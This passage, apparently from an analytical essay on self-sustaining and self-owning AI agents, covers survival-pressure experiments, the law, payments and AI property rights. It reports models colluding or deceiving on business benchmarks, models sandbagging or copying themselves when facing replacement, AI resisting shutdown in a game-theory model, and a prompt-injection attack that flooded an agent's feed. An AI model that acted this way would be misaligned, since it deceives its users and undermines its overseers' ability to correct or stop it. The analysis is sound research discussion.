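The agents were far from self-sustaining. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, they earned 944 units, about a quarter of the roughly 3,840 they needed to cover their costs if every model call was charged. The average agent lasted 11 days.

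Zhang and Shang then made two relevant changes, each in four worlds. In one group, they removed the sentence telling agents to survive but left the energy rules in place. In the other, they kept the energy balances on display but removed the consequences, so that an agent with no energy could carry on as before. They compared both groups with the same four ordinary worlds. The totals below follow from their published counts and differences:

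| Total across four worlds | Ordinary worlds | No instruction to survive | No consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers of energy | 41 | 46 | 1 |
| Transfers that kept the recipient running | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| Loans | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Promises of access to work | 9 | 6 | 36 |

Removing the instruction to survive had little effect on transfers. Loans fell sharply, but they fell just as much in another group where Zhang and Shang replaced political words such as "leader" with neutral symbols. The most likely explanation is that the ordinary worlds happened to have an unusually high number of loans.

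Removing the consequences almost ended transfers, but agents continued to compete for work. The four worlds held 89 contested elections, and candidates sometimes promised work in exchange for votes. These promises rose from 9 to 36, but the rise may exaggerate the change in behaviour, because all the agents in these worlds survived the full 25 days and had more time to make promises than agents in the ordinary worlds. They also had more time to make transfers, which makes the fall in transfers more striking.

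However, GPT agents in two worlds accounted for 39 of the 40 lost transfers. DeepSeek agents had made very few transfers even when energy mattered. All the additional promises came from DeepSeek worlds. Four worlds are too few to show how language models behave in general.

The experiment is good evidence that agents can respond to real constraints without being told to care about survival, but weaker evidence that they have a drive to survive. The transfers mostly measure whether agents help each other, since an agent that gives away energy stops sooner. An agent might want energy only because it can't solve more problems after it stops. The agents also kept competing for work when they no longer needed it to keep running, so a wish to survive can't explain all the competition.

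Zhang and Shang checked whether agents kept their promises of work. Across all 24 worlds, they found 54 such promises and only two clear breaches, though many promises never came due, for example because the candidate lost the election. They didn't test whether an agent would lie, break rules or resist a person who tried to shut it down.

Editing the prompt may not be enough for a company like iLands. If agents still lose their budgets when they fail to find work, they may keep pestering strangers even if nobody mentions survival to them. A sponsor could instead fund an agent for a fixed period regardless of its earnings, or limit whom it can contact.

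### Agents that refused or did nothing

Pressure to earn doesn't always lead to misconduct. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Vending-Bench 2 and never lied, so a model can do well there without deception. In the June games, GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude and still finished ahead of Fable 5, which had started all the cartels.

Other comparisons are less encouraging. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model, which fixed prices less often than its predecessors but also earned much less. Honesty was probably not the main reason it earned less, since it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and often left its machine mostly empty. Similarly, Opus 5.5's refusal to collude can't explain why it earned less than Opus 5 in solo runs, where it had nobody to collude with.

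A model's reasons for refusing also matter, because one that behaves well only to avoid being caught may behave worse in a business that nobody watches closely. Opus 4.8 turned down collusion, seemingly because of the risk of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids acts that others could easily detect, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

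Other agents avoided harm by doing very little, like GPT-6.2 Astra in MMM-Bench and the agents that slept through most of the Bottleneck Labs trial. A sponsor may prefer inaction to 50 unwanted invoices, but an inactive agent can't pay for its inference.

Whether an agent is worth running despite its misconduct depends on how often the misconduct happens and how much it costs. Suppose an agent makes $200 a month after its running costs, but each month has a 2% chance of causing a dispute that costs its sponsor $15,000. The expected cost of disputes is $300 a month, so the sponsor would be better off without the agent. Now suppose a ban on contacting strangers lowers the agent's profit to $150 a month and the chance of a dispute to 0.2%. The expected cost falls to $30, and the agent is worth $120 a month. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a sponsor may gain from restricting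 an agent even when that reduces its earnings.

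## What do law, banks and platforms allow?

Banks, payment companies and marketplaces want to know who their customers are, partly because somebody has to answer the complaint and pay for the damage when an agent causes a dispute. An AI agent can't open an ordinary bank account because it isn't a legal person that a bank can identify and a court can hold to a contract. Agents that do business today use the identity of a person or a company.

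### The identity requirement

US banks must collect a name, address and identification number from each new customer, and a date of birth if the customer is human. When a company opens an account, the bank must also identify someone who controls it. Card processors make similar checks, partly because they may have to refund buyers if a business takes their money and disappears. Cloud hosts and marketplaces often ask for less, but they usually want a payment card, and a bank has already identified the cardholder.

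The agents in earlier trials met these requirements through their sponsors. Luna pays its staff from the shop's bank account, and a ChatGPT user's dot shops with the user's money. This suits the sponsors, because the account holder can close the account and has the legal right to the money in it.

Without such help, even a sign-up form that asks for a birth date can stop an honest agent, as happened to Claude in Andon Labs' trial of online businesses.

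Cryptocurrency replaces one part of this system, the account that holds and sends money. Qu and colleagues explain that a wallet doesn't require a verified identity and that nobody can disable it. An agent can also pay some computing bills from the wallet, as automatons do on Conway Cloud.

But a wallet doesn't bring in customers who pay by card, and it doesn't let an agent sign a lease or sue a client who refuses to pay. All 12 sales in Andon Labs' trial came through Google Ads, which requires its own account. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can also freeze it at any address. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law that takes effect by January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to do this when they receive a lawful order. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but its price can fall sharply just before an agent's hosting bill is due.

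An agent that isn't a legal person can control a wallet by holding its keys, but it can't own the money in it, so a court would probably look for a person or company with a claim to the funds.

### Who is responsible for what an agent does?

Courts currently treat the people and companies behind an agent as responsible for its acts. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers, without deciding whether they were liable. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

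Several parties may share the blame. If a restaurant's agent orders the wrong cooking oil and a customer has an allergic reaction, the customer would probably sue the restaurant. The restaurant might then try to recover its losses from the agent's seller, but the seller's terms of service may limit how much it has to pay.

Contract law dealt with automated buying long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviews the terms. A restaurant therefore can't refuse to pay for eggs just because its software placed the order. But it may have a defence if the wholesaler should have realised that an order for 10,000 eggs was a mistake.

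The US E-Sign Act of 2000 protects a contract made by a software agent only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. A self-owning agent may have no such person. If it sold a sailor a month of weather forecasts and stopped after a week, the sailor might have nobody to sue. The agent would also struggle to enforce a contract in its own name, so it would probably have to demand payment in advance.

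### Can a platform exclude a user's agent?

A platform may want to refuse an agent even when the user is easy to identify. The main US test is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can find and buy products through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

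Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that Amazon at first won a district court order barring the assistant, issued on 9 March 2026. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the assistant, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

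The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step and never contact Amazon's servers.

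The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the assistant's help, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal charges. They also found little evidence of lasting harm to Amazon, which had argued, for example, that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

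Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences", according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

But the ruling doesn't give agents a right to enter any website. It concerns a preliminary order and only two anti-hacking laws, and a footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has since invoked those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions the users had accepted. The next day Amazon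 filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law.

Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Amazon sells a lot of advertising on those pages, so it would have a commercial reason to exclude even a perfectly behaved agent.

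The August ruling may protect always-on agents less than it protects Comet. Cooley warns that an AI company takes a greater legal risk if its own servers contact the website directly, and Muse and OpenAI's dots both work from computers in the cloud. The judges also left open whether a more autonomous agent would change the result. A self-owning agent would be in an even weaker position, because it would have no user whom a court could treat as the visitor.

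The ruling could also move the legal risk to customers. Law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. Suing its own customers would be unpopular, so Amazon may prefer to keep blocking agents. For now, a large platform can often block an agent it can detect, whether or not it would win in court.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some states have barred AI agents from becoming legal persons. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts such bills in 12 states since 2022, of which Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. Tennessee's passed the state Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), and the Oklahoma House passed one 94 to 2.

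Utah's law is particularly broad. It forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI (Utah Legislature, 2024). It defines personhood to include the rights and obligations of "a person other than an individual", which would cover a status like a corporation's. Utah therefore couldn't let people sue an agent directly without changing the law, even if the agent gained no rights in return. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged the law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

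Many supporters of a ban want to stop companies from blaming their software. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill spoke of preventing companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* argues that a ban doesn't make companies more accountable, because existing law can hold several parties responsible. AI Frontiers adds that a ban could make it harder to hold anyone liable if an advanced agent causes harm that no particular person could have foreseen or prevented.

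Each reply seems right for a different kind of agent. If a telephone company's billing agent overcharges customers, they can sue the company with or without a ban. If an agent has no owner and nobody can find its developer, the agent itself is the only possible defendant left, and a ban rules it out. The bans have little effect today because AI systems are not legal persons anyway. The Regulatory Review article recommends that the bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, but none of the bills or laws it covers includes such a clause.

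### A company with no members

An agent might not need to be a legal person if it could run a company that already is one. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued this in 2014 and 2015. In his scheme, a person sets up a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, the LLC equivalent of a shareholder. The company's operating agreement, its internal rulebook, commits it to do whatever a piece of software decides. The person then withdraws. If the company survives without a member, it can own property and make contracts as the software directs.

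A model law for LLCs poses an obvious difficulty because it dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Bayern replied that the operating agreement can override this default. In a 2018 article, the lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of LLC law. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor then at UCLA, found Bayern's argument convincing and alarming. LoPucki expected criminals to find such companies useful, and doubted that states would forbid them, because states compete to register companies.

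AI Frontiers notes that the personhood laws don't address whether non-persons can run corporations. Some newer bills would bar AI from owning property or holding corporate office. Bayern's company might still be allowed under these bills, because the company would own the property and the software would hold no formal office.

Even if the argument succeeded, the agent would still face practical problems. A bank that asks who controls the company would need a human's name, and a cautious landlord or supplier might want a personal guarantee. Some organisations already operate without owners. A charity has no shareholders, and Truth Terminal has a foundation to manage its assets. But charities and foundations have human directors or trustees with legal duties, and a memberless company would remove those people.

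### Bonds and frozen assets

Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could give a self-owning agent a limited legal status without human-like rights. People could sue the agent, and courts could fine it, order it to stop, or freeze or seize its funds. The agent would also have to carry insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside to pay for harm.

The size of the bond matters. Consider the agent from the last section that makes $200 a month but has a 2% monthly chance of causing $15,000 of harm. A ban on contacting strangers lowers these to $150 and 0.2%. Suppose the agent has no owner and $1,000 in its wallet, and that tying up $15,000 in a bond costs 5% a year, or $62.50 a month. The agent's expected monthly result depends on what a victim can collect:

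| What a victim can collect | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 | $150 |
| The $1,000 in the wallet | $180 | $148 |
| A $15,000 bond | −$162.50 | $57.50 |

Only the full bond makes the safer policy more profitable from month to month. Freezing the wallet might still deter an agent that expects to earn for years, because it could lose all its future income. AI Frontiers similarly argues that an agent with its own goals would have something to lose, because it would need money or computing to pursue them. But the victim would recover only $1,000 of the $15,000.

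An agent with $1,000 would also need someone else to provide the bond. An investor who risks $15,000 would want a fee and probably some control over what the agent does. An insurer would have to charge at least $30 a month if the agent follows the ban and $300 if it doesn't, so it would want to check the agent's policy. Either the investor or the insurer would take over part of a sponsor's role.

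Qu and colleagues recognise that a developer could use an agent's legal status to avoid liability, by leaving all the blame with an agent that has no money. They would therefore still hold anyone who materially enables or benefits from an agent's deployment partly liable, especially if required safeguards are missing. This could make self-owning agents harder to finance. The investor in Maxwell's StorJ arguably benefits, because they earn interest on the money they lend to start a new branch. If one branch in 50 caused $15,000 of harm and the investor had to pay for it, they would need an extra $300 of interest on every loan to cover this.

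They also propose preventive measures, such as monitoring automated rentals of computing for unusual patterns and checking for a human in sensitive settings. These checks would also slow down legitimate users, since a shopper's agent might fail them as often as a fraudster's.

### Who gains from a missing owner?

Having an identifiable owner is worth money to most businesses. Claude's energy-report business charged builders $79 per report. If 1% of such reports contained an error that cost the builder $2,000, the right to recover that loss would be worth about $20 per report. A seller that nobody could sue would have to charge about $59 to offer builders the same value.

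The discount would be tiny for a 2-cent list of recalled medicines, as long as no one relied on it for anything important. Agents without owners would therefore compete best for very small purchases, where there is little money to earn.

Ownerless agents could appeal to people who want to cause harm without being blamed. Qu and colleagues point out that liability deters people only if someone identifiable remains accountable, and that ideological or malicious developers may not care about the legal risk. An agent that copies itself and changes its own methods may also become hard to trace to whoever launched it. Qu and colleagues expect regulation to reduce the number of such agents but not eliminate them.

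However, a developer who releases a dangerous agent can be liable even if they give up all its profits. Anonymity does protect wrongdoers, but it is harder to preserve if the agent keeps sending its creator money. The law therefore gives developers who want a lasting, legitimate income a reason to remain identifiable owners. Untraceable agents most benefit people who expect victims to look for them. Banks and marketplaces that can't tell these people's agents from harmless experiments have good reason to refuse both.

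## Who gains when an agent keeps its own earnings?

Even if the law and the banks allowed an agent to own itself, somebody would have to decide to let it keep its money. Suppose the agent that sells weather forecasts to sailors makes $200 a month after running costs. The programmer who wrote it could collect that money, and it isn't obvious what they would gain by giving it up.

### Why owners keep the surplus

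Companies pay wages because people would otherwise work elsewhere or not at all, and they give shares and bonuses because people try harder when they gain from the results. An agent works when someone instructs it to. *The Agent Economy* proposes that agents own assets and trade as the equals of humans, but it also describes machines as having no intrinsic motivation or drive to prosper, so paying such an agent more would not change its work.

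If an agent needs money to do its job better, for instance to buy more detailed satellite data, the programmer can leave $150 a month in its wallet and still own the money, just as shareholders can leave profits in a company.

An owner can also stop the agent or give it different work when conditions change. Suppose a free weather app has an even chance of taking most of the agent's customers, which would turn the agent's $200 monthly profit into a $100 loss. If nobody could stop the agent, it would make $50 a month on average. An owner who could switch it off would avoid the losses and average $100. An owner who could switch it to selling tide tables, for a profit of $80 a month, would average $140.

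A self-owning agent might adapt in the same way. However, Qu and colleagues mostly consider agents that can change their methods but not the goals their developers gave them, such as long-term survival. An agent with that goal might spend its savings trying to win back sailors when a sensible owner would close the business and keep the money.

### Protection from bans

Qu and colleagues' main reply is that independence protects an agent's income from account suspensions. If the forecasting agent depended on one account and had a 10% chance each month of losing it and going out of business, it would last ten months on average and make $2,000. If moving freely between hosts and holding its own money lowered that risk to 2%, it would last 50 months on average and make $10,000. The programmer would then earn more from any share above 20% than from all the profits of the dependent agent, but would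 earn nothing if the agent kept everything.

The threat of bans can therefore justify giving up a lot of control and some of the profit, but not all of it. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself:

| Arrangement | Where the money goes | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent wallets | Each copy keeps everything it earns | Nothing |
| Shared wallet | All copies pay into one wallet and draw on it | Access to the money, and the power to stop the copies by withdrawing it |
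| Taxed wallets | Each copy has a private wallet and sends the developer part of any balance above a threshold | A share of the profits |

Under a 40% tax with a threshold of $500, for example, a copy with $700 in its wallet would send the developer $80.

Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed wallets to appear first because both benefit the developer. The taxed wallet is probably the better investment. If a stablecoin issuer froze a shared wallet, every copy would run out of money at once, whereas freezing a private wallet would stop only one copy. But a developer who collects the tax still owns part of the agent, much as an author may still collect royalties on a book they can no longer change.

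Copying also uses up some of the profit. A group of copies survives only if it adds new ones at least as fast as platforms ban old ones. If ten copies each have a 10% monthly chance of a ban, the group loses about one a month. If a replacement costs $300 to set up, replacing the lost copies takes an average of $30 a month from each copy's $200.

So far, few people seem to be working on agents that fund themselves. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which classifies work that combines AI agents with blockchains, finds that most of it concerns agents that assist humans. Agents that fund themselves from their own blockchain revenue are one of the emptiest categories. The paper treats this gap as an opportunity, but it may also mean that developers have not found a good reason to build such agents.

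### A promise not to interfere

Customers may trust an agent more if its maker can't interfere with it. Suppose 1,000 people each want to deposit $1,000 with an agent that will invest it, but think there is a 2% chance each year that the maker will take the money and disappear. Each expects to lose $20 a year on average from this risk. A maker who could prove that theft was impossible could charge them up to $20,000 a year more in total, without making the agent any better at investing.

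Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people with experience of such agents and analysed ten recorded talks. They found that trust was the main reason for building agents that control their own money. One interviewee said people trust these agents because "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped", meaning that no person can suddenly sell everything and crash the price. Another pointed out that an agent can keep carrying out a group's policy after the people who wrote it have left.

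A maker can't establish this kind of trust just by promising to stay away, because they might have kept a copy of the keys. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* argues that agents such as Truth Terminal can't prove their autonomy for this reason, and presents an agent called TEE_HEE that is supposed to be able to. TEE_HEE has exclusive control of an account on X and a cryptocurrency wallet. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer's hardware that even the machine's administrator can't look into or alter. A typical setup works as follows:

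1. The host loads the agent's program into the sealed area.
2. The program generates the private key for its wallet there, so no person ever sees the key.
3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it, which produces a proof called an attestation.
4. Customers check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published code.

If the fingerprints match, customers know which program holds the key. They can then read its code, or pay an expert to, and find out whether the maker left a way to withdraw their money.

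Customers still have to trust that the hardware has no flaw and that the expert missed nothing. Oasis' *The Future of Crypto x AI*, a blog post from a company that sells this technology, also calls for repeated attestation, a way for anyone to rebuild the program from its source code, and a decentralised service for managing keys. The key service helps because a host that can't see into the sealed area can still switch the machine off, and the agent might then lose its only key. But customers have to trust the key service too. As Hu and colleagues put it, removing the need to trust one party often just moves trust to code, hardware or the people who set the rules.

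Many agents also depend on a model outside the sealed area. If the forecasting agent sends its questions to a model company, that company can change the answers or close the account. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said most current agents collapse when someone cuts off their data or model access. Some Nvidia chips can run AI models in sealed memory, which would make anyone using an openly available model less dependent on model companies.

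Sealing an agent doesn't improve its judgement. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) warns that blockchain "does not make agents trustworthy" and doesn't solve prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in text that an agent reads. During the Spore.fun experiment, according to one interviewee, attackers flooded an agent's social media feed with messages about a crypto token until the agent believed it owned the token. Sealed hardware can't prevent this, because the program is running exactly as its developer wrote it.

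The maker of a faulty agent would normally stop it and fix it, but a maker who can do this can also interfere for their own benefit, so customers still have to trust the maker. Spore.fun's developers tried to avoid this problem with an automatic rule that makes the server stop an agent if its crypto token loses value for two weeks. Customers don't have to trust anyone to apply this rule, but it removes unpopular agents rather than harmful ones. Other developers let a group of people jointly approve updates or freeze the agent. This seems a sensible compromise, though it makes the agent independent of its maker but not of the group.

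The promise can be worth a lot to people who deposit their savings, and very little to a sailor who pays $2 for a forecast and can see the next day whether it was right. Even for the savers, the maker only has to give up the power to take deposits and change the rules. The sealed program could still pay the maker a fee of 1% a year, or $10,000 on deposits of $1 million, and customers could see the fee in the code. *A maker can make a credible promise not to interfere without giving up the surplus.*

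There may be exceptions where the maker's profit is the problem. Suppose an agent decides which charities receive grants, and donors can't easily tell whether it has chosen well. A maker who kept the surplus could profit by having the agent do less research. Donors often prefer non-profits for a similar reason. But somebody would still have to pay the developer to build the agent, and donors who paid would probably want to control it together, which would make it resemble a member-owned cooperative.

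Hu and colleagues' study is better evidence of why builders give up control than of whether doing so is profitable. They recruited known developers and people those developers recommended, and didn't measure what customers would pay for a sealed agent. Five of the 13 interviewees worked for companies that provide decentralised computing or hosting. Like Conway, such companies can profit from renting computers to agents regardless of who keeps the surplus.

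### People who don't want the money

Qu and colleagues point out that developers launched Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the free-software project GNU as experiments, not for profit. Some people will probably release self-owning agents as experiments too. Others will have political reasons, since Hu and colleagues' interviewees also valued resistance to censorship and disliked the concentration of power in large companies.

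However, an old copy of a GNU program can sit on a disk for years at almost no cost, while an agent has to keep paying for inference. An enthusiast could fund a small agent, since a gift of around $1,300, invested at 5%, would pay for 15 minutes of work a day at the rate in Anthropic's coding example. But the agent's survival wouldn't show that it had found paying customers.

A developer might also release an agent for publicity, or to avoid blame for what it does. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said their team felt legally responsible for an agent because the team controlled whether it kept running, even though someone else had launched its coin. A developer might see giving up that control as a way to avoid responsibility, although a court might still hold the developer liable.

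All these motives are easier to act on when an agent earns very little. Giving away an agent that makes $2 a month costs its developer $24 a year, while giving away one that makes $20,000 a month costs $240,000. So we should expect people to give away mostly agents that weren't worth much to own.

### Should AI systems be able to own property?

The case for keeping the surplus assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it gets paid. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider future AI systems that would care. They argue that the law should let these systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can, because these rights would give the systems a reason to cooperate with humans.

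Their argument concerns AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what people will do and are at least moderately powerful. As evidence that such systems may be coming, they cite tests in which models that expected to be replaced made subtle mistakes on purpose or tried to copy themselves to another server. Today an AI system is its owner's property, and a company would want to shut down or retrain one whose goals differed from its own. The system would therefore have a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game in which each side can try to disable or destroy the other:

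| | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans don't attack** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help much, because it already expects people to shut it down.

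A legal right not to be shut down might not help either. It would benefit the AI only at humans' expense, so the AI would have reason to doubt that humans would respect it for long. Making the right generous enough can also be impossible. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI from fighting back. They would be left with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

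Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. In the model, each trade that a court can enforce is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. The AI needs property rights for this to work, because its owner can currently take whatever it earns and forbid any deal.

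The model leaves out the fact that people usually care less about gains that are further away. Salib and Goldstein write that including this would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but it can also make cooperation fail altogether. If each trade is worth a fraction $d$ less than the one before, then even an endless series of trades beats a surprise attack only if

$$\frac{3}{d} > 5{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad d < 0.06\%$$

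With one trade a day, both sides would have to discount the future by less than about 20% a year. With one trade a week, the limit would be about 3%.

Fear could also prevent cooperation. Even if future trade were worth 6,000 to each side, a side that was sure it would be attacked would do better to attack too, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. With these payoffs, trading is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to trade too.

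People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have it even if AI became better than humans at everything. Suppose an hour of an AI's time is worth $1,000, and it could do a job in five minutes. Those five minutes are worth about $83, so the AI would gain by paying a person $20 to spend an hour on the job instead.

Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues that AI systems might leave human property alone even if they don't need human labour. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he compares humans to Alaskans. The other 49 US states could change the constitution and take everything Alaskans own, but this would make everyone else's property less secure. Similarly, AI systems might respect human property because they expect newer models to make them obsolete one day and would want to keep their own savings. The host, Daniel Filan,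 suggested that they might take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that an obsolete AI would then be in that group. This reply is weaker if AI systems can upgrade themselves indefinitely, since they would have less reason to fear becoming obsolete.

Neither version applies to the forecasting agent. Assadi said that property rights make sense only for AI systems whose desires persist from one situation to another, and not for models like Claude Opus 4.5. If an agent has no such desires, letting it own money gives it nothing to lose.

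If AI systems did have such desires, owners might have a commercial reason to pay them. If giving an AI 10% of its revenue raised that revenue by 15%, its owner would come out 3.5% ahead. But building an AI that worked just as hard for nothing would usually be more profitable. Salib and Goldstein themselves expect companies to replace an AI that shares 40% of their goals with one that shares 80%. Assadi agreed with Filan that, other things being equal, someone building an AI to do work wouldn't want it to prefer retirement, although the prospect of retiring rich might make it work harder.

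In an earlier interview, AXRP's *44* (2025), Salib acknowledged that if a law gave these rights to every AI above a certain level of ability, it would be very hard to make money from such systems, and companies might stop building them or move abroad. Salib suggested that an AI could instead owe its creators 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had received 100 times what they put in. On an investment of $10 million, an AI paying 20% would have to take in $5 billion to clear the debt. This resembles Qu and colleagues' taxed wallet, except that the payments eventually end.

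Companies are unlikely to grant these rights voluntarily, because the safety benefits would mostly go to other people. Suppose that letting one AI keep its earnings cost its maker $10 million and reduced the expected damage from conflict by $100 million, spread over everyone in the world. Humanity would gain far more than the maker lost, but the maker would still lose almost $10 million, and a competitor that kept its AI's earnings would have more to spend on its next model. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose a change in the law, and their argument is no reason to expect the market to produce self-owning agents without one.

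## Would competition favour agents that sustain themselves?

A kind of agent can become common even if hardly anyone wants it. Suppose a few hobbyists release agents that pay their own running costs. If these agents last longer than others and give rise to more agents like themselves, their numbers will grow.

### The selection argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution by natural selection can occur outside biology, wherever three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). Retention doesn't require agents to reproduce, since later agents will resemble a successful one if developers copy its design.

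Among agents that live on their earnings, the profitable kinds would spread. An agent might earn $40 for a programming job, spend $30 on computing, and save the rest. Later agents would inherit its notes on what worked. Agents that lose money would stop running, so the surviving notes would come from profitable ones. This could be much faster than biological evolution, because agents can write down useful lessons instead of relying on random mutations. They might also learn that taking a deposit and not doing the job is more profitable, and pass that on.

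A small advantage can be enough. Suppose there are 100 agents, of which 90 contact only people who have asked to hear from them and ten email strangers. The number of polite agents stays constant, while the number of pushy ones grows by 20% a month because some strangers buy. After $n$ months, the share of pushy agents is

$$\frac{10 \times 1.2^n}{90 + 10 \times 1.2^n}$$

which reaches one half after about a year, even though nobody prefers to buy from them. The process can also run backwards. If email companies and marketplaces shut down more than one in six of the pushy agents each month, their numbers will fall.

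### Do existing agents meet the conditions?

Existing agents vary in their models, instructions and tools, but less than one might expect from their number, because many run on the same few models.

Retention of successful traits is less reliable. Some traits carry over because developers copy one another's software and agents keep notes. But Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that technologies have tangled lines of descent, because companies borrow from their competitors and engineers often replace a design instead of adjusting it. When a vendor moves all its agents to a new model, they all change at once, whether or not they were making money. This weakens the link between an agent's earnings and its successors' traits.

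Survival that depends on earnings is the hardest condition to find. The pharmacy's stock agent keeps running as long as the hospital pays for it. Agents meant to support themselves have mostly been funded by creators or speculators, and even Spore.fun selected for popular crypto tokens instead of useful work. Selection also can't sustain a population in which every agent loses money, as all 15 businesses did in Andon Labs' latest trial.

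Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check for five properties before deciding whether a group of agents can evolve. A typical commercial agent and Conway Research's Automaton compare as follows:

| Property | Typical commercial agent | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Starts new agents without human help | No, people start them | Yes, if it can pay |
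| Passes on what it has learned | Only if the vendor or user arranges it | Yes, through a child's instructions |
| Changes its own methods | Within limits that people set | Yes, it can rewrite most of its code |
| Faces selection | Yes, by customers and sponsors | Yes, by its balance, which its creator can top up |
| Can act on the outside world | Yes, within its permissions | Yes, through a rented computer and a wallet |

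The Automaton's design therefore includes all five, but there is no good evidence that automatons make a profit. Copying is probably not the main obstacle, since *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. Each copy would still need computing power, and a copy that couldn't earn enough to pay for it would have to find a sponsor or steal.

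### Useful agents and agents that are hard to remove

Hendrycks lists several traits that could help an AI system spread, including being useful, only seeming useful, and being hard to switch off. If a company has two equally good systems and has built its daily operations around one, it will probably remove the other. The company keeps the first because removing it would be inconvenient, and customers gain nothing from that.

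Boudry and Friederich reply that people still decide which AI systems to develop and release, so the process is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild. Breeders made many dogs gentle by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Competition between companies can work similarly. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI must be safe, since people also breed fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

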